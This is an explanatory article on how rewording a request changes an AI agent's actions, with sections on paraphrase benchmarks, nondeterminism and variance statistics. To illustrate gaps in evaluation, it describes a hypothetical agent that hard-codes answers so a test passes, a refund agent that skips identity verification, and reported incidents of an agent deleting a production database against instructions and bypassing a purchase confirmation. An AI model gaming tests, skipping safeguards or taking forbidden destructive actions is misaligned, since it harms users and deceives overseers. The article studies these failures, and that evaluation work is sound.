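# How Much an AI Agent's Behaviour Changes with the Wording of a Request, and What This Means for Deploying It

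## How an agent can pass the same test and behave differently

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling software tools in a loop and reading their results. One tool might search a company's orders, and another might send a payment. The scaffold, which some authors call a harness, supplies the model's instructions, its tools and the loop itself. Companies use agents to write code, manage databases and answer customers, and they usually test an agent before releasing it to the public. Test scores can miss much of what an agent does, because rewording a request can change which tools the agent calls, which checks it skips and how much the run costs, even when the task and the end result stay the same.

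### One refund, two phrasings

Suppose a shop runs a refund agent whose scaffold gives it four tools: find_order looks up a purchase, verify_identity checks that the person writing is the buyer, check_policy reads the shop's rules on returns, and issue_refund pays the refund. The shop's instructions require an identity check before any payment, but the scaffold relies on the model to make the calls. A customer with a broken kettle might write either of two messages.

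| | Phrasing A | Phrasing B |
|---|---|---|
| Message | "Could you refund order 4417? The kettle arrived broken." | "The kettle in order 4417 arrived broken. Please refund it." |
| Tool calls | find_order, verify_identity, check_policy, issue_refund | find_order, check_policy, issue_refund |
| Final database | Order 4417 refunded once, in full | Order 4417 refunded once, in full |
| Functional test | Pass | Pass |

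A phrasing is one wording of a request or instruction. A paraphrase set is a group of phrasings written to ask for exactly the same thing, and A and B form a small one. The trace of a run is the ordered record of the agent's tool calls, their arguments and its final reply. A functional test checks only the end result, such as the final state of a database or whether a program passes its unit tests (small automatic checks on parts of the code).

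Both runs pass because three of the four tools only read information, so the final state of the database depends on issue_refund alone. A functional test therefore gives the same result whether or not the agent checked the customer's identity. Repeating the test would not reveal the difference. Evaluators sometimes report pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, which is a much stricter standard than pass@k, the probability that at least one does. But an agent that issues the correct refund every time gets a perfect pass^k under both phrasings, even if it never verifies the customer's identity under B.

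### Equal scores from different policies

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, argue that this is a general weakness of judging agents by results. They use "equifinality", a term from the behavioural sciences, for cases where different routes lead to the same endpoint. In one of their scenarios, two agents must fix a bug in a developer's code, and each scores 1 if the modified code passes all the unit tests provided and 0 if it doesn't. One agent hard-codes the correct answers for the failing cases. The other works out what class of bug the failures belong to and repairs the algorithm. Both score 1, though the hard-coded patch will probably fail on the next input that the tests don't cover. A reviewer can see the difference by opening the file, whereas the refund agent's database doesn't show how the agent reached its result.

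The argument has a compact formal version. Call an agent's policy π: the rule that takes it from what it has seen so far to its next action. Let M(π) be the policy's score, and let φ(π) be some property of its behaviour that people care about. If two policies exist with

M(π₁) = M(π₂) but φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂),

then M does not identify φ, and nobody can read the property off the score. A behavioural test adds another function, computed from traces, that must differ whenever φ differs. For the refund agent, M is the state of the database and φ is whether the agent verifies identity before it pays. The added test could be as simple as looking for verify_identity ahead of issue_refund in the trace. Strictly, the refund agent has a single policy that responds differently to two inputs, whereas the paper compares two agents, but the identification problem is the same.

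A sceptic can reply that the shop wrote a poor test, and that adding the identity check to the pass conditions would resolve the puzzle. Cherep and colleagues accept that their scenarios can be read as badly specified scores, but they answer that a property can be added to a score only after someone has noticed it and worked out how to measure it. This answer is only half convincing for the refund agent, since the shop wrote the rule and could have tested for it. It is more convincing for habits that no one thought to write a rule about, such as opening twenty customer records to find one order.

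The scenarios are thought experiments, so they show that the problem is possible but not how common it is. There are measured precedents in robotics, however. Cherep and colleagues cite Seyde and colleagues (2021), who restricted a controller to full power or none and found that it matched conventional controllers on standard benchmarks. On a physical machine, such control can damage the hardware.

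### Chance, wording and changes to the system

Behavioural variance here means differences between traces or outcomes on the same task. It can come from chance, the phrasing of the request, or changes to the model, scaffold or tools.

Run-to-run variance is the difference that chance produces between repeated runs of the same phrasing. Phrasing variance is the difference between phrasings that remains after accounting for run-to-run variance. If the shop has seen only one run of A and one run of B, it can't tell whether the wording mattered. Perhaps the agent skips verify_identity in one run out of five under either message, and the single run of B happened to be one of those. To find out, the shop has to run each phrasing repeatedly and compare the results statistically. Changes to the system are easier to rule out, at least in principle, because a team can hold the model version, settings,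 scaffold and tools fixed during the comparison.

### Why identical requests give different runs

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token it knows, and the software picks one. Raising a setting called temperature makes the software more likely to pick improbable tokens. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, and in theory the same input should then give the same output every time.

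Even at temperature 0, a model often doesn't give the same output for the same input. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tells developers on its *Method* page for the temperature setting that even at 0.0, results "will not be fully deterministic". The differences start with rounding. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ very slightly from a + (b + c). *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. Adding them in two different orders gives sums that differ in the last binary digit in BF16, a 16-bit number format commonly used to run models, but agree in the 32-bit format FP32.

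Such errors matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In one pair of runs that Yuan and colleagues compared, the two most likely next words were "know" and "have". "Know" led by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, and "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in the other, so greedy decoding chose different words. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the two answers then diverge. An agent's runs can diverge further than a chatbot's, because a different word can lead to a different tool call, which returns a different result for the model to read.

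Yuan and colleagues tested how much this could shift scores by giving four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters identical questions on twelve hardware set-ups, using greedy decoding. The set-ups combined two types of graphics processor, two processor counts and three batch sizes. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so a single changed answer moves accuracy by more than 3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. The four models answered mathematics and programming questions, and none worked as an agent.

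When a customer sends the same message twice to the same service, the sums can come out differently even on the same hardware. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, attributed most of this variation to load in a September 2025 passage quoted by Willison (2025). Providers process many users' requests together in batches. The size of a batch rises and falls with traffic, and it affects how the software groups its sums, so the refund agent's run can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The lab disputed an older explanation, that parallel processing changes the order of addition depending on which computation finishes first, because running a language model usually involves no additions of that kind. Engineers can remove the effect of batch size, but the model then runs more slowly. ICLR Blogposts' *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models* reports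 that a job that took 26 seconds on standard serving software took 55 seconds in a deterministic version, and 42 after some optimisation.

Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, measured how much two models' answers varied at temperature zero when prompts were repeated exactly and when they were reworded. The score was the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs, so 0.24 over thirty runs would mean about seven different texts. Exact repeats gave 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for llama3.1-8b. With synonyms and small rephrasings, the scores rose to 0.57 and 0.27. These higher scores reflect ordinary chance as well as the changes in wording. Both models are small and old, each run was a single written answer, and the measure counted every difference in the text, even harmless ones.

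The advice to "set the temperature to zero" no longer applies to some newer models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* advises developers moving to Claude Fable 5.2 to leave the setting out, and notes that some values return an error. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 does not offer the setting. The experimenters ran GPT-5 three times on the same task, writing test cases for 43 software requirements. The success rate stayed close to 96% each time, even though the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the requirements. For the other 33, the number stayed the same, but the cases themselves may have differed.

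### Changes that nobody made to the request

Switching models can also change the trace the shop gets from the same message. Claude models have an effort setting that controls how deeply the model thinks. When a request didn't specify effort, Claude Opus 5 defaulted to high. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that Opus 5.5 defaults to medium, and on Fable 5.2 the default is high again. No error appears when the default changes. Anthropic writes that for a developer moving from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, the change "shows up only as different cost, latency, and results".

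Models also differ in what they do at the same setting. In a coding product at high effort levels, Anthropic observed Fable 5.2 starting subagents (agents that work for the main one) to review its own work. Fable 5.1 did not do this on the same tasks. Subagents can make up a large part of a session's cost, so a company that checked only whether the code passed its tests might not notice the difference until it saw its bill.

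In the refund example, a shop using Opus 5 could have made sure verify_identity ran, because Opus 5 let developers force a call to a named tool. The newer models Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 reject such requests, and Anthropic advises developers to name the tool in the instructions instead. Whether the identity check runs then depends on how the model responds to the wording of those instructions, unless the shop builds the check into issue_refund itself.

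### From prompt formats to agents

Research on wording began with models that answered questions. Sclar and colleagues (2023) compared prompt formats that meant the same but differed in details such as spacing and punctuation, and found accuracy differences of up to 76 points between the best format and the worst. According to a fair objection in ICLR Blogposts, measures of this type can exaggerate brittleness if no one would ever use the worst prompt. But a format that suited one model did not necessarily suit another, so developers could not just look up a good one. Mizrahi and colleagues asked researchers to evaluate models over many prompts instead of one. Both studies tested older models, and neither involved an agent. In a quiz, a model's sensitivity to wording affects its score when it picks a wrong option, but the refund agent's behaviour can also change in other ways.

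For agents, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure repetition and rewording separately. Their consistency metrics repeat one task under identical conditions and ask whether the agent succeeds equally often, takes similar actions and uses similar resources. Prompt robustness covers rewording, with "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as their example of two requests that should lead to the same place. The formula is

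prompt robustness = min(accuracy on reworded tasks ÷ accuracy on the original wording, 1).

A refund agent that always follows the longer trace under A and the shorter one under B would get perfect scores for action consistency, because repeated runs of either message match exactly, and for prompt robustness, because every reworded run passes. It would still skip the identity check for every customer who writes like B. Rabanser and colleagues also have a compliance metric, which uses a language model to check each task for violations of a list of constraints. This metric could catch the omission if the identity check is on the list and the model detects that it is missing.

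Other studies have the same gap. Those that reword requests mostly measure whether the agent succeeds, and those that compare actions mostly repeat one identical request. Comparing actions across the two phrasings would reveal the missing call, but researchers have tried this combination least.

Some of the differences such a comparison finds will be harmless. The shop would have lost nothing if the agent had read the returns policy before verifying the customer. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that consistent actions may even be undesirable in open-ended creative work, though varying actions make an agent harder to audit and its costs harder to budget.

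### What deployment changes

During testing, developers choose the wording. They may write one request per task and adjust the agent's instructions until that request works. After release, users phrase requests themselves, and they cannot know that a different sentence would have triggered a different check. A system can work perfectly for one person and fail for another who wants the same thing but, as ICLR Blogposts puts it, "simply types differently".

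A reader can ignore an odd answer from a chatbot, but an agent's payment has already left the account by the time anyone reads the trace. Rabanser and colleagues list recent failures, including a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and a purchase by OpenAI's Operator agent that bypassed the user's confirmation. Neither case is evidence about wording, but the Operator purchase resembles the refund under B because in both cases a safeguard between the request and the payment failed.

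In the shop's functional test, the person asking for the refund was always the person who had bought the kettle, so leaving out verify_identity didn't affect the result. Once the agent is open to the public, an impostor who has an order number and sends a message like B will get the refund.

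## Writing test requests that differ only in wording

To find out whether wording changes its refund agent's behaviour, the shop needs messages that ask for exactly the same thing in different words. Two such messages about a kettle are easy to write by hand, but a benchmark needs hundreds or thousands of paraphrases, so researchers usually have a language model write them. The model may add a fact or drop a condition, and an agent that then behaves differently may only be doing what the new request asked.

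### From one request to a fixed set

The tester first decides which text to reword. An agent reads the user's message, the company's standing instructions and the descriptions of its tools, and a change to any of them can alter its behaviour. Customers control only the message, so the tester rewords it to find out what they will encounter. Rewording the instructions shows how much depends on the company's own drafting. It helps to test these separately. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, score renamed tool parameters under a separate metric from prompt robustness. Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* that most earlier robustness studies changed the system's side and left the user's instruction unchanged.

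Kim, Song and colleagues built their paraphrase set, ALFWorld-Para, from ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores. The game's instructions, such as "put a book in sidetable", come from 12 templates. The researchers split each instruction into its action words and its object words. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote alternatives for each part separately, so "put" might become "could you put" and "book" might become "novel". They then prompted a model to reject candidates that changed the meaning or sounded unnatural, and a program combined the rest. Applying 29 types of rewording to each of 226 instructions produced 6,554 paraphrases. Because the two parts vary independently, the researchers can trace a failure to the action words or the object words, which they couldn't do if the whole sentence were rewritten freely.

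Three people then compared 328 of the paraphrases with their originals. They finished before any agent ran, so nobody could reject a paraphrase because an agent had failed on it. After settling the split votes, the researchers counted 319 pairs (97.3%) as equivalent. The other nine used loose or archaic synonyms, such as "saucepan" for a pot and "cackleberry" for an egg. The researchers kept these in the benchmark to include rare vocabulary. A stricter reader might object to more of the set. For example, one type of rewording turns the instruction about the book into "is the book in the sidetable yet?", and a literal-minded helper could answer "no" without moving the book.

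The last step is to fix the set of paraphrases before testing. If each model got new ones, a difference between two models' results could come from the paraphrases. Rabanser and colleagues generate their variants once per benchmark and store them. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) derive the random choices in their rule-based edits from the text of the original question, so repeating the experiment produces the same variants.

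Even a paraphrase that preserves the meaning can expose a fault outside the model. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a component of the scaffold matched each request to a step in a work plan. It misread some reworded requests and reported to the agent that a step was already done or blocked when it was still due. The agent then skipped the step, although it understood the same words without the component's advice. A shop's scaffold that looks for the word "refund" could similarly misread a request for "money back".

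### The Princeton protocol

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA consists of general questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. In the τ-bench tasks they used, the agent serves a simulated airline customer and passes if the final database matches a target. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote five reworded variants of each task. The protocol defines four levels of rewording strength.

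| Level | Temperature | What GPT-4o may change |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.7 | Synonyms, formality, active or passive voice |
| Medium | 0.8 | Order of information, sentence structure, perspective |
| Strong | 0.9 | Conversational rewrites, implicit information, personas |
| Naturalistic | 0.9 | Typos, abbreviations, fragments, casual punctuation |

The published results use the naturalistic level unless the paper states otherwise. GPT-4o's instructions for this level require it to preserve all the original information, but they also suggest hedges such as "I think" and self-corrections such as "I mean...". These aims can conflict, because "I think I want a refund" is a less firm request than "I want a refund". Software then removes leftover formatting and discards any variant shorter than ten characters, but neither step checks whether the variant has the same meaning as the original.

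A τ-bench conversation continues after the opening message, so rewording only that message could make the customer switch oddly from sloppy fragments to careful prose. The protocol therefore adds a style directive to the simulated customer's instructions. The published example, for the strong level, specifies contractions, filler words and a relaxed tone. This is more realistic, but every message from the customer can change, and a chattier customer may also volunteer different details. A τ-bench result from this protocol therefore can't isolate the effect of one reworded sentence.

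### Paraphrases that change the task

Some of the protocol's published examples change the exact meaning it is meant to keep. One GAIA question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, according to the latest census. The agent has to work out the country, then the capital, and then find the figure. One naturalistic variant opens with "hey so the eiffel tower is in france right?" and goes on to ask about Paris, so the agent only has to look up the figure.

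An agent that failed the original could pass this variant, which would raise its accuracy on reworded tasks and hide a failure elsewhere. The trace would probably get shorter too. Anyone comparing traces might attribute the change in behaviour to casual spelling when the extra information caused it.

The airline example has another problem, which is that its variants change what the customer is asking for. The original customer would like to leave after 11 AM and has three checked bags. In one variant, from the strong level, the customer wants "nothing before 11 AM", which turns a preference into a limit. In the other, the customer would prefer not to leave "super early, so after 11 works", which is weaker than the original. If the only cheap flight left at 10:30, a sensible agent might offer it to the second customer but not the first. The first variant also mentions three bags without saying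 that they are to be checked, so an agent could reasonably ask about hand luggage or book fewer checked bags and still fail the database test.

Some of these changes make a task easier and others make it harder, so a simple correction to the score would not remove their effect. Two tasks are too few to show how common such errors are, but Rabanser and colleagues chose them as examples of faithful rewording, which suggests that changes in meaning are easy to overlook.

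### The same end state, not the same text

Once the set is ready, the tester needs a rule for what should stay the same. Software engineers have used such rules since 1998, when T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing, a method for when nobody knows the correct output. A metamorphic relation is a rule for how the result should change, or stay the same, when the tester changes the input in a known way. For example, 3 and −3 have the same square, so a squaring program that gives different results for them has a bug. The tester can tell this without knowing that the answer is 9. Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable* that a team can write a relation once and apply it to any number of inputs.

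For a model that answers questions, the obvious relation to test is that a paraphrase should get the same answer. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests, using 36 relations, on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2 in language tasks. They reviewed 937 reported violations by hand and found that only about 62% were real faults. Some false alarms occurred because the rewording had changed the meaning, and others because two different outputs were both acceptable.

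Agents make the problem of acceptable differences worse. "I've refunded order 4417" and "Your money is on its way" are different texts that may follow the same payment. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, therefore compares the state of the system after each run. Let S₀ be the initial state, and let S and S′ be the final states after the original and the reworded request. A verifier v returns 1 if the goal has been reached and 0 if it hasn't. For a rewording that should make no difference, the relation is

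v(S, S₀) = v(S′, S₀).

In one of Gupta's tasks, the agent must book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for Bob. The verifier checks that the reservation on that flight is confirmed and in Bob's name, so the agent may search, compare and reply in any way.

The relation holds even when both runs fail, so it doesn't show whether the agent is any good. It also requires only that the verdicts match, so the final states can differ. If the agent booked the right flight under one phrasing and both flights under the other, the verifier as described would pass both runs. Like any functional test, the relation would not detect that the refund agent skipped the identity check, so the shop would also have to check the traces under every phrasing.

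Gupta lists nine kinds of change. The table shows each one applied to the kettle request, with a judgement on whether the result is a paraphrase.

| Change | Kettle example | Is it a paraphrase? |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "refund" becomes "reimburse" | Usually |
| Full rewrite by a model | The whole message changes | Only if nothing is added or lost |
| Voice | "The courier broke it" becomes "It was broken by the courier" | Yes |
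| Reordering | The fault comes before the order number | Yes |
| Split or merge | Two sentences become one | Yes |
| Date format | "3 March 2026" becomes "2026-03-03" | Yes |
| Relative time | "3 March" becomes "yesterday" | Only if the agent knows today's date |
| Distractor | The customer adds that the toaster works well | No |
| Correction | "Order 4471, sorry, I mean 4417" | No |

Real customers do write messages with distractors and corrections, and a good agent should cope with them. But ignoring a fact or discarding a number is an extra task. ReliabilityBench adds both as the strength of the changes increases. Its formal definition puts distractors at the medium level and corrections at the heavy one, but its description of the experiments puts both at medium. Since both versions include distractors at the medium level, a fall in success there can't be attributed to paraphrasing alone.

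The same difficulty affects *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026), which applied eight relations to 19 science problems that seven models solved in writing. One relation repeats the original unchanged, which is a useful control because any difference must come from chance. Another, called contrastive, adds comparisons with alternative scenarios or common misconceptions. The researchers included it as a stress test and acknowledge that it does not strictly preserve meaning, but it caused some of their most striking losses. Someone who read only the overall claim that models are fragile under equivalent wording could easily miss this.

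### How to check that two requests are equivalent

Many researchers use another model to compare the paraphrase with the original. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini judged whether each expressed the same intent without adding or removing constraints. A further model checked that each text followed from the other. Using different models to write and judge the paraphrases makes it less likely that a model will approve its own mistake, but different models can still miss the same errors.

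Automated checks can pass paraphrases that change what a request asks for. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied robot policies, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. They accepted a paraphrase only if a language model judged it equivalent to the original and its score for similarity in meaning exceeded a threshold. One researcher on the team then reviewed the 240 paraphrases used in the experiments, asking whether a robot that had done exactly what the original asked would also have done exactly what the paraphrase asked. For 78 of them (32%), it would not have.

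One person made these judgements, knowing the hypotheses but not which type of paraphrase each item was. The review is valuable because Li and colleagues then recalculated their results using only the paraphrases judged equivalent, and every estimated loss stayed within its original 95% interval. On one set of tasks, the older policy, OpenVLA, lost 31.8 points on the equivalent paraphrases and 55.8 on those that changed the task. Including the paraphrases that changed the task therefore exaggerated the effect of wording on that set, but the effect remained without them.

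Human reviewers often report much better figures. For *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), five annotators checked about 1,250 pairs from four sets of mathematics and factual questions, and agreement was above 92% on every set. Li and colleagues' reviewer may have been stricter, but the material also matters. A loosely reworded factual question can still have the same answer, while a small change in a spatial phrase can send a robot to a different bowl. People also disagree about ordinary words. The three annotators of ALFWorld-Para were unanimous on only 88.1% of pairs. People usually review only a sample, so a rare but serious error can remain in the rest.

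A third option is to check paraphrases against the known solution. In AgentDiff, a small model sees the original question, the paraphrase and the reference answer, and it accepts the paraphrase if correct solutions would give the same answer. This catches a changed number in a mathematics problem. It would not catch the Eiffel Tower variant, because both versions have the population of Paris as their answer. It also would not separate the three airline requests if the reference booking left at noon, because that flight would suit all three. Zhang and Guo also count inserted distractors as changes of presentation, since the answer stays the same, so their "equivalent" covers more than paraphrases.

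For requests with a regular structure, the tester can compare the parts of the original and the reworded version. *Does Continual Imitation Learning Remain Grounded?* (2026) describes each robot instruction by its action, object, relation, target and attribute. A paraphrase must leave all five unchanged, and a "minimal contrast" changes exactly one. This comparison detects only changes to the listed parts. None of the five covers how strongly the customer feels about leaving after 11, so the tester would miss a change in the strength of that preference unless they added a part for it.

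The contrasts also show whether the agent responds to what a request asks for. In a test with only paraphrases, an agent that refunded every order it found would do equally well on every version of the kettle request and look perfectly robust. Adding a message that asks for a replacement would reveal the problem, because the agent would still issue a refund.

No check catches every problem, so a shop would do well to have a model screen the request pairs and people review the ones its conclusions depend on. It can keep doubtful pairs if it labels them before the test and reports the results with and without them.

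### Style and missing information in coding requests

Real users often write casually and leave out information. If a benchmark changes both at once, a developer can't tell whether the agent struggled with the style or lacked a fact. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that modify software, separates the two more carefully than other studies do.

The researchers compared 718 real prompts from SWE-chat, a collection of recorded sessions with coding agents, with 1,229 problem statements from two standard benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. They divided each bug report into five fields: the problem, the desired behaviour, steps to reproduce the fault, details of the computing environment, and anything else. For feature requests, the fields were the requested feature, the motivation, and anything else. In 88% of the real prompts, the user gave only the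 problem or feature, sometimes with miscellaneous context, compared with 7% of the benchmark statements. Users stated the desired behaviour in 5.4% of real bug reports, compared with 73.5% of those in the benchmarks. Most real prompts (87%) were casual in style, while most benchmark statements (94%) were formal.

To vary these properties independently, GPT-5.4 first sorted the original text into the fields without rewriting it. It then rephrased the fields in the style most common among real users: casual, imperative, confident and not in the first person. Code, error messages and file paths stayed unchanged. Two annotators reviewed 100 rephrased tasks and agreed that 99 fully preserved the information. This process produced 381 task families, of which 192 are bug fixes and 189 are feature requests. All versions of a request within a family share the same software, required fix and tests.

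Seven models attempted the tasks: DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash, MiMo V2.5 Pro and V2.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3. Each used the same simple scaffold and ran three times under each condition. When the requests matched real ones in both content and style, the share of tasks solved fell by 6.4 percentage points on average, and by 4.0 to 8.0 points for individual models. The drop was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for feature requests. Six of the seven models also cost more to run, by 6.2% on average. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second in the ranking, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus, which costs about two and a half times as much per task.

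Kim, Gwon and colleagues then used the two DeepSeek and two MiMo models to find the cause. The table gives the average change in the share of tasks solved, in percentage points.

| Change to the request | Bug fixes | Feature requests |
|---|---|---|
| Casual rewrite with all information kept | 0.0 | −1.8 |
| Removing reproduction steps, environment and other context | −1.8 | Not applicable |
| Then removing the desired behaviour | −8.0 | Not applicable |
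| Removing the motivation | Not applicable | −3.4 |

Changing only the style of a request made no statistically significant difference in any of the eight comparisons (four models, two types of task). Removing the description of the desired behaviour significantly hurt all four models. The evidence on removing the motivation is weaker, since the loss was significant only for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Most of the gap between benchmarks and real requests in this experiment therefore seems to come from what users leave out. A developer could address this by having the agent ask what should happen instead of the bug, which would help more than training it on slang.

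Wording may still matter to coding agents despite this result. The rewritten requests mostly used one style and left technical text unchanged, so they did not test the effect of a mistyped file name. Some tasks could also have become easier and others harder without much change in the averages. For DeepSeek V4 Pro on feature requests, the 95% interval for the effect of style ran from a loss of 8.8 points to a gain of 3.6, so a meaningful effect is still possible. The researchers measured success, cost and the number of steps, but did not compare which actions the agents took. They also left out the strongest coding models of the time.

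An earlier benchmark, *Saving SWE-Bench* by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, also turned formal coding tasks into messages resembling those that developers send. According to Kim, Gwon and colleagues, its method draws on patterns in real interactions but changes several properties of each request at once. This suits a company that wants to know how its agent will handle realistic messages. However, the company can't determine whether casual language or missing details caused a change in performance, so the results don't measure the effect of wording alone.

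### Real requests and invented ones

The Princeton protocol and RealSWE are both meant to produce natural messages, but they base them on different sources. GPT-4o invents typos and fragments from a description of how people type, with no measured rate for each habit. If it makes twice as many typos as the shop's customers do, the test will overstate the problems that typos cause. The test may also miss habits that nobody thought to describe. Invented phrasings do have practical advantages, since a team can produce them before it has any users and apply them to tasks with known correct outcomes.

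Messages from real traffic show what people actually write, but they rarely come in sets that differ only in wording. If one customer asks about a kettle and another about a coat, a difference between their traces could come from the goods, the order or the words. Access is also a problem. Kim, Gwon and colleagues note that outsiders can't inspect or use the benchmark that Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, built from real sessions. Their solution was to measure the content and style of real prompts, then impose those patterns on tasks that already had tests. The shop could do the same with old customer emails, testing a missing order number separately from slang because it changes the information in the request.

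Even requests recorded from real use need careful checking. SWE-chat contains sessions that developers agreed to record with one particular tool, so its users may not be typical. The researchers kept only the first request in each session and selected those that asked for new code or debugging, which left 1,589. They then removed 871 of these, more than half, because they were not usable examples of people's writing. Of those removed, 542 were text that a language model had generated, mostly plans from the coding agent Claude Code, and 273 contained wrapper text that other software had added. Removing them was right for a study of how people phrase requests, but a company testing a coding agent for release might want to keep them as a separate group, because its agent will receive such messages too.

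## Separating the effect of wording from chance

Once the shop has a fixed paraphrase set, it can test whether the phrasing changes the agent's behaviour. It needs a crossed design, with M phrasings of one request, K repeated runs of each, and the rest of the system unchanged. Every run should start from a fresh copy of the database. Shuffling the order of the runs also helps prevent a busy afternoon on the provider's servers from affecting only one phrasing.

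If a test runs each prompt only once, no later analysis can make up for the missing repeats. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) states that a single-run design "cannot compute its own noise floor". Chance variation then looks like an effect of something else. In the creative tasks of *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), 10–34% of the variance in outputs was between repeated answers from the same model to the same prompt. A tester who took one sample per prompt could easily attribute that variation to the prompts.

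### Splitting the variance

Let Y be 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let pᵢ be the true success rate of phrasing i. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p). For a run that uses a phrasing picked at random, the law of total variance gives

Var(Y) = Var(pᵢ) + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

Var(pᵢ) is the phrasing variance, and the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the run-to-run variance. The phrasing variance is zero if all phrasings have the same success rate, and the run-to-run variance is zero if each phrasing either always works or always fails. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the same equation with benchmark questions in place of phrasings.

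The shop doesn't know the true rates, only the share of K runs that succeeded under each phrasing. These observed rates would differ somewhat even if the true ones were equal, because an average of K runs still has a chance variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K. The sample variance of the observed rates, s², therefore contains both the phrasing variance and this leftover chance. Putting observed rates into p(1 − p) gives a slightly low figure on average, which multiplying by K/(K − 1) corrects. The K cancels, and the estimate becomes

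phrasing variance ≈ s² − average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/(K − 1),

where pᵢ now stands for the observed rate. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, use this estimator for coding problems, but the algebra is the same for phrasings.

Y could also record something other than success, such as whether the agent called verify_identity before paying. The shop could then measure the effect of wording on that single action. To compare whole traces, it would need a measure of the distance between them instead of a rate.

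### Five phrasings, twenty runs each

Suppose the shop runs five phrasings of the kettle request 20 times each.

| Phrasing | Successes out of 20 | Rate p | p(1 − p)/19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.0047 |
| 3 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.0047 |
| 4 | 17 | 0.85 | 0.0067 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.0126 |

The mean rate is 0.84, and the sample variance of the five rates is 0.0193. The last column averages 0.0063, which is the variance expected from chance alone and roughly a third of the total. Subtracting this chance variance leaves a phrasing variance of 0.0130, or a standard deviation of about 0.11.

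That standard deviation depends entirely on phrasing 5, so it doesn't show that every phrasing is a little off. Without phrasing 5, the sample variance of the rates is 0.0017 and the chance part is 0.0047, so the estimate is negative. A variance can't be negative, so the usual practice is to report zero, meaning that the other four phrasings differ no more than chance would make them. A chi-square test on all five gives a probability of about 2% that phrasings with the same true rate would differ this much, though the test is only approximate with so few failures. The sensible next step is to run phrasing 5 another 20 times and see whether it does badly again.

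The shop can also calculate how much of the variance in single-run outcomes comes from wording. Phrasing contributes 0.013 and run-to-run variation about 0.125, so phrasing accounts for 9% of the total of 0.138. This share is called the intraclass correlation. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend reporting it for agents, with tasks as the groups. A high value is good in that case because it means that results depend on the difficulty of the task and not on the agent's inconsistency, but it is bad when the groups are phrasings. The problem isn't small even at 9%, because a customer who always writes like phrasing 5 will face a 40% failure rate.

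Pooling all 100 runs would hide this. Treating them as 100 unrelated requests gives the 84% success rate a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. But the runs used only five phrasings, so as an estimate for new phrasings, the rate has a standard error of 6.2 points. More runs of the same five would barely reduce that error.

### What small samples do to the gap between best and worst

Many reports give the gap between the best and worst phrasing because it is easy to understand, but chance alone can produce a large gap. Suppose that all five phrasings had a true success rate of 0.84 and the shop ran each only five times. The expected gap, calculated from the exact binomial distribution, would be 0.34. This is almost the same as the gap of 0.35 in the example above, where one phrasing probably was worse. With equally good phrasings, the gap would still be at least 0.40 in about six out of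 ten such tests.

The gap also grows with the number of phrasings, because adding a phrasing can widen the gap but never narrow it. The next table gives the average gap that chance alone produces at a true rate of 0.84.

| Number of phrasings | 5 runs each | 20 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

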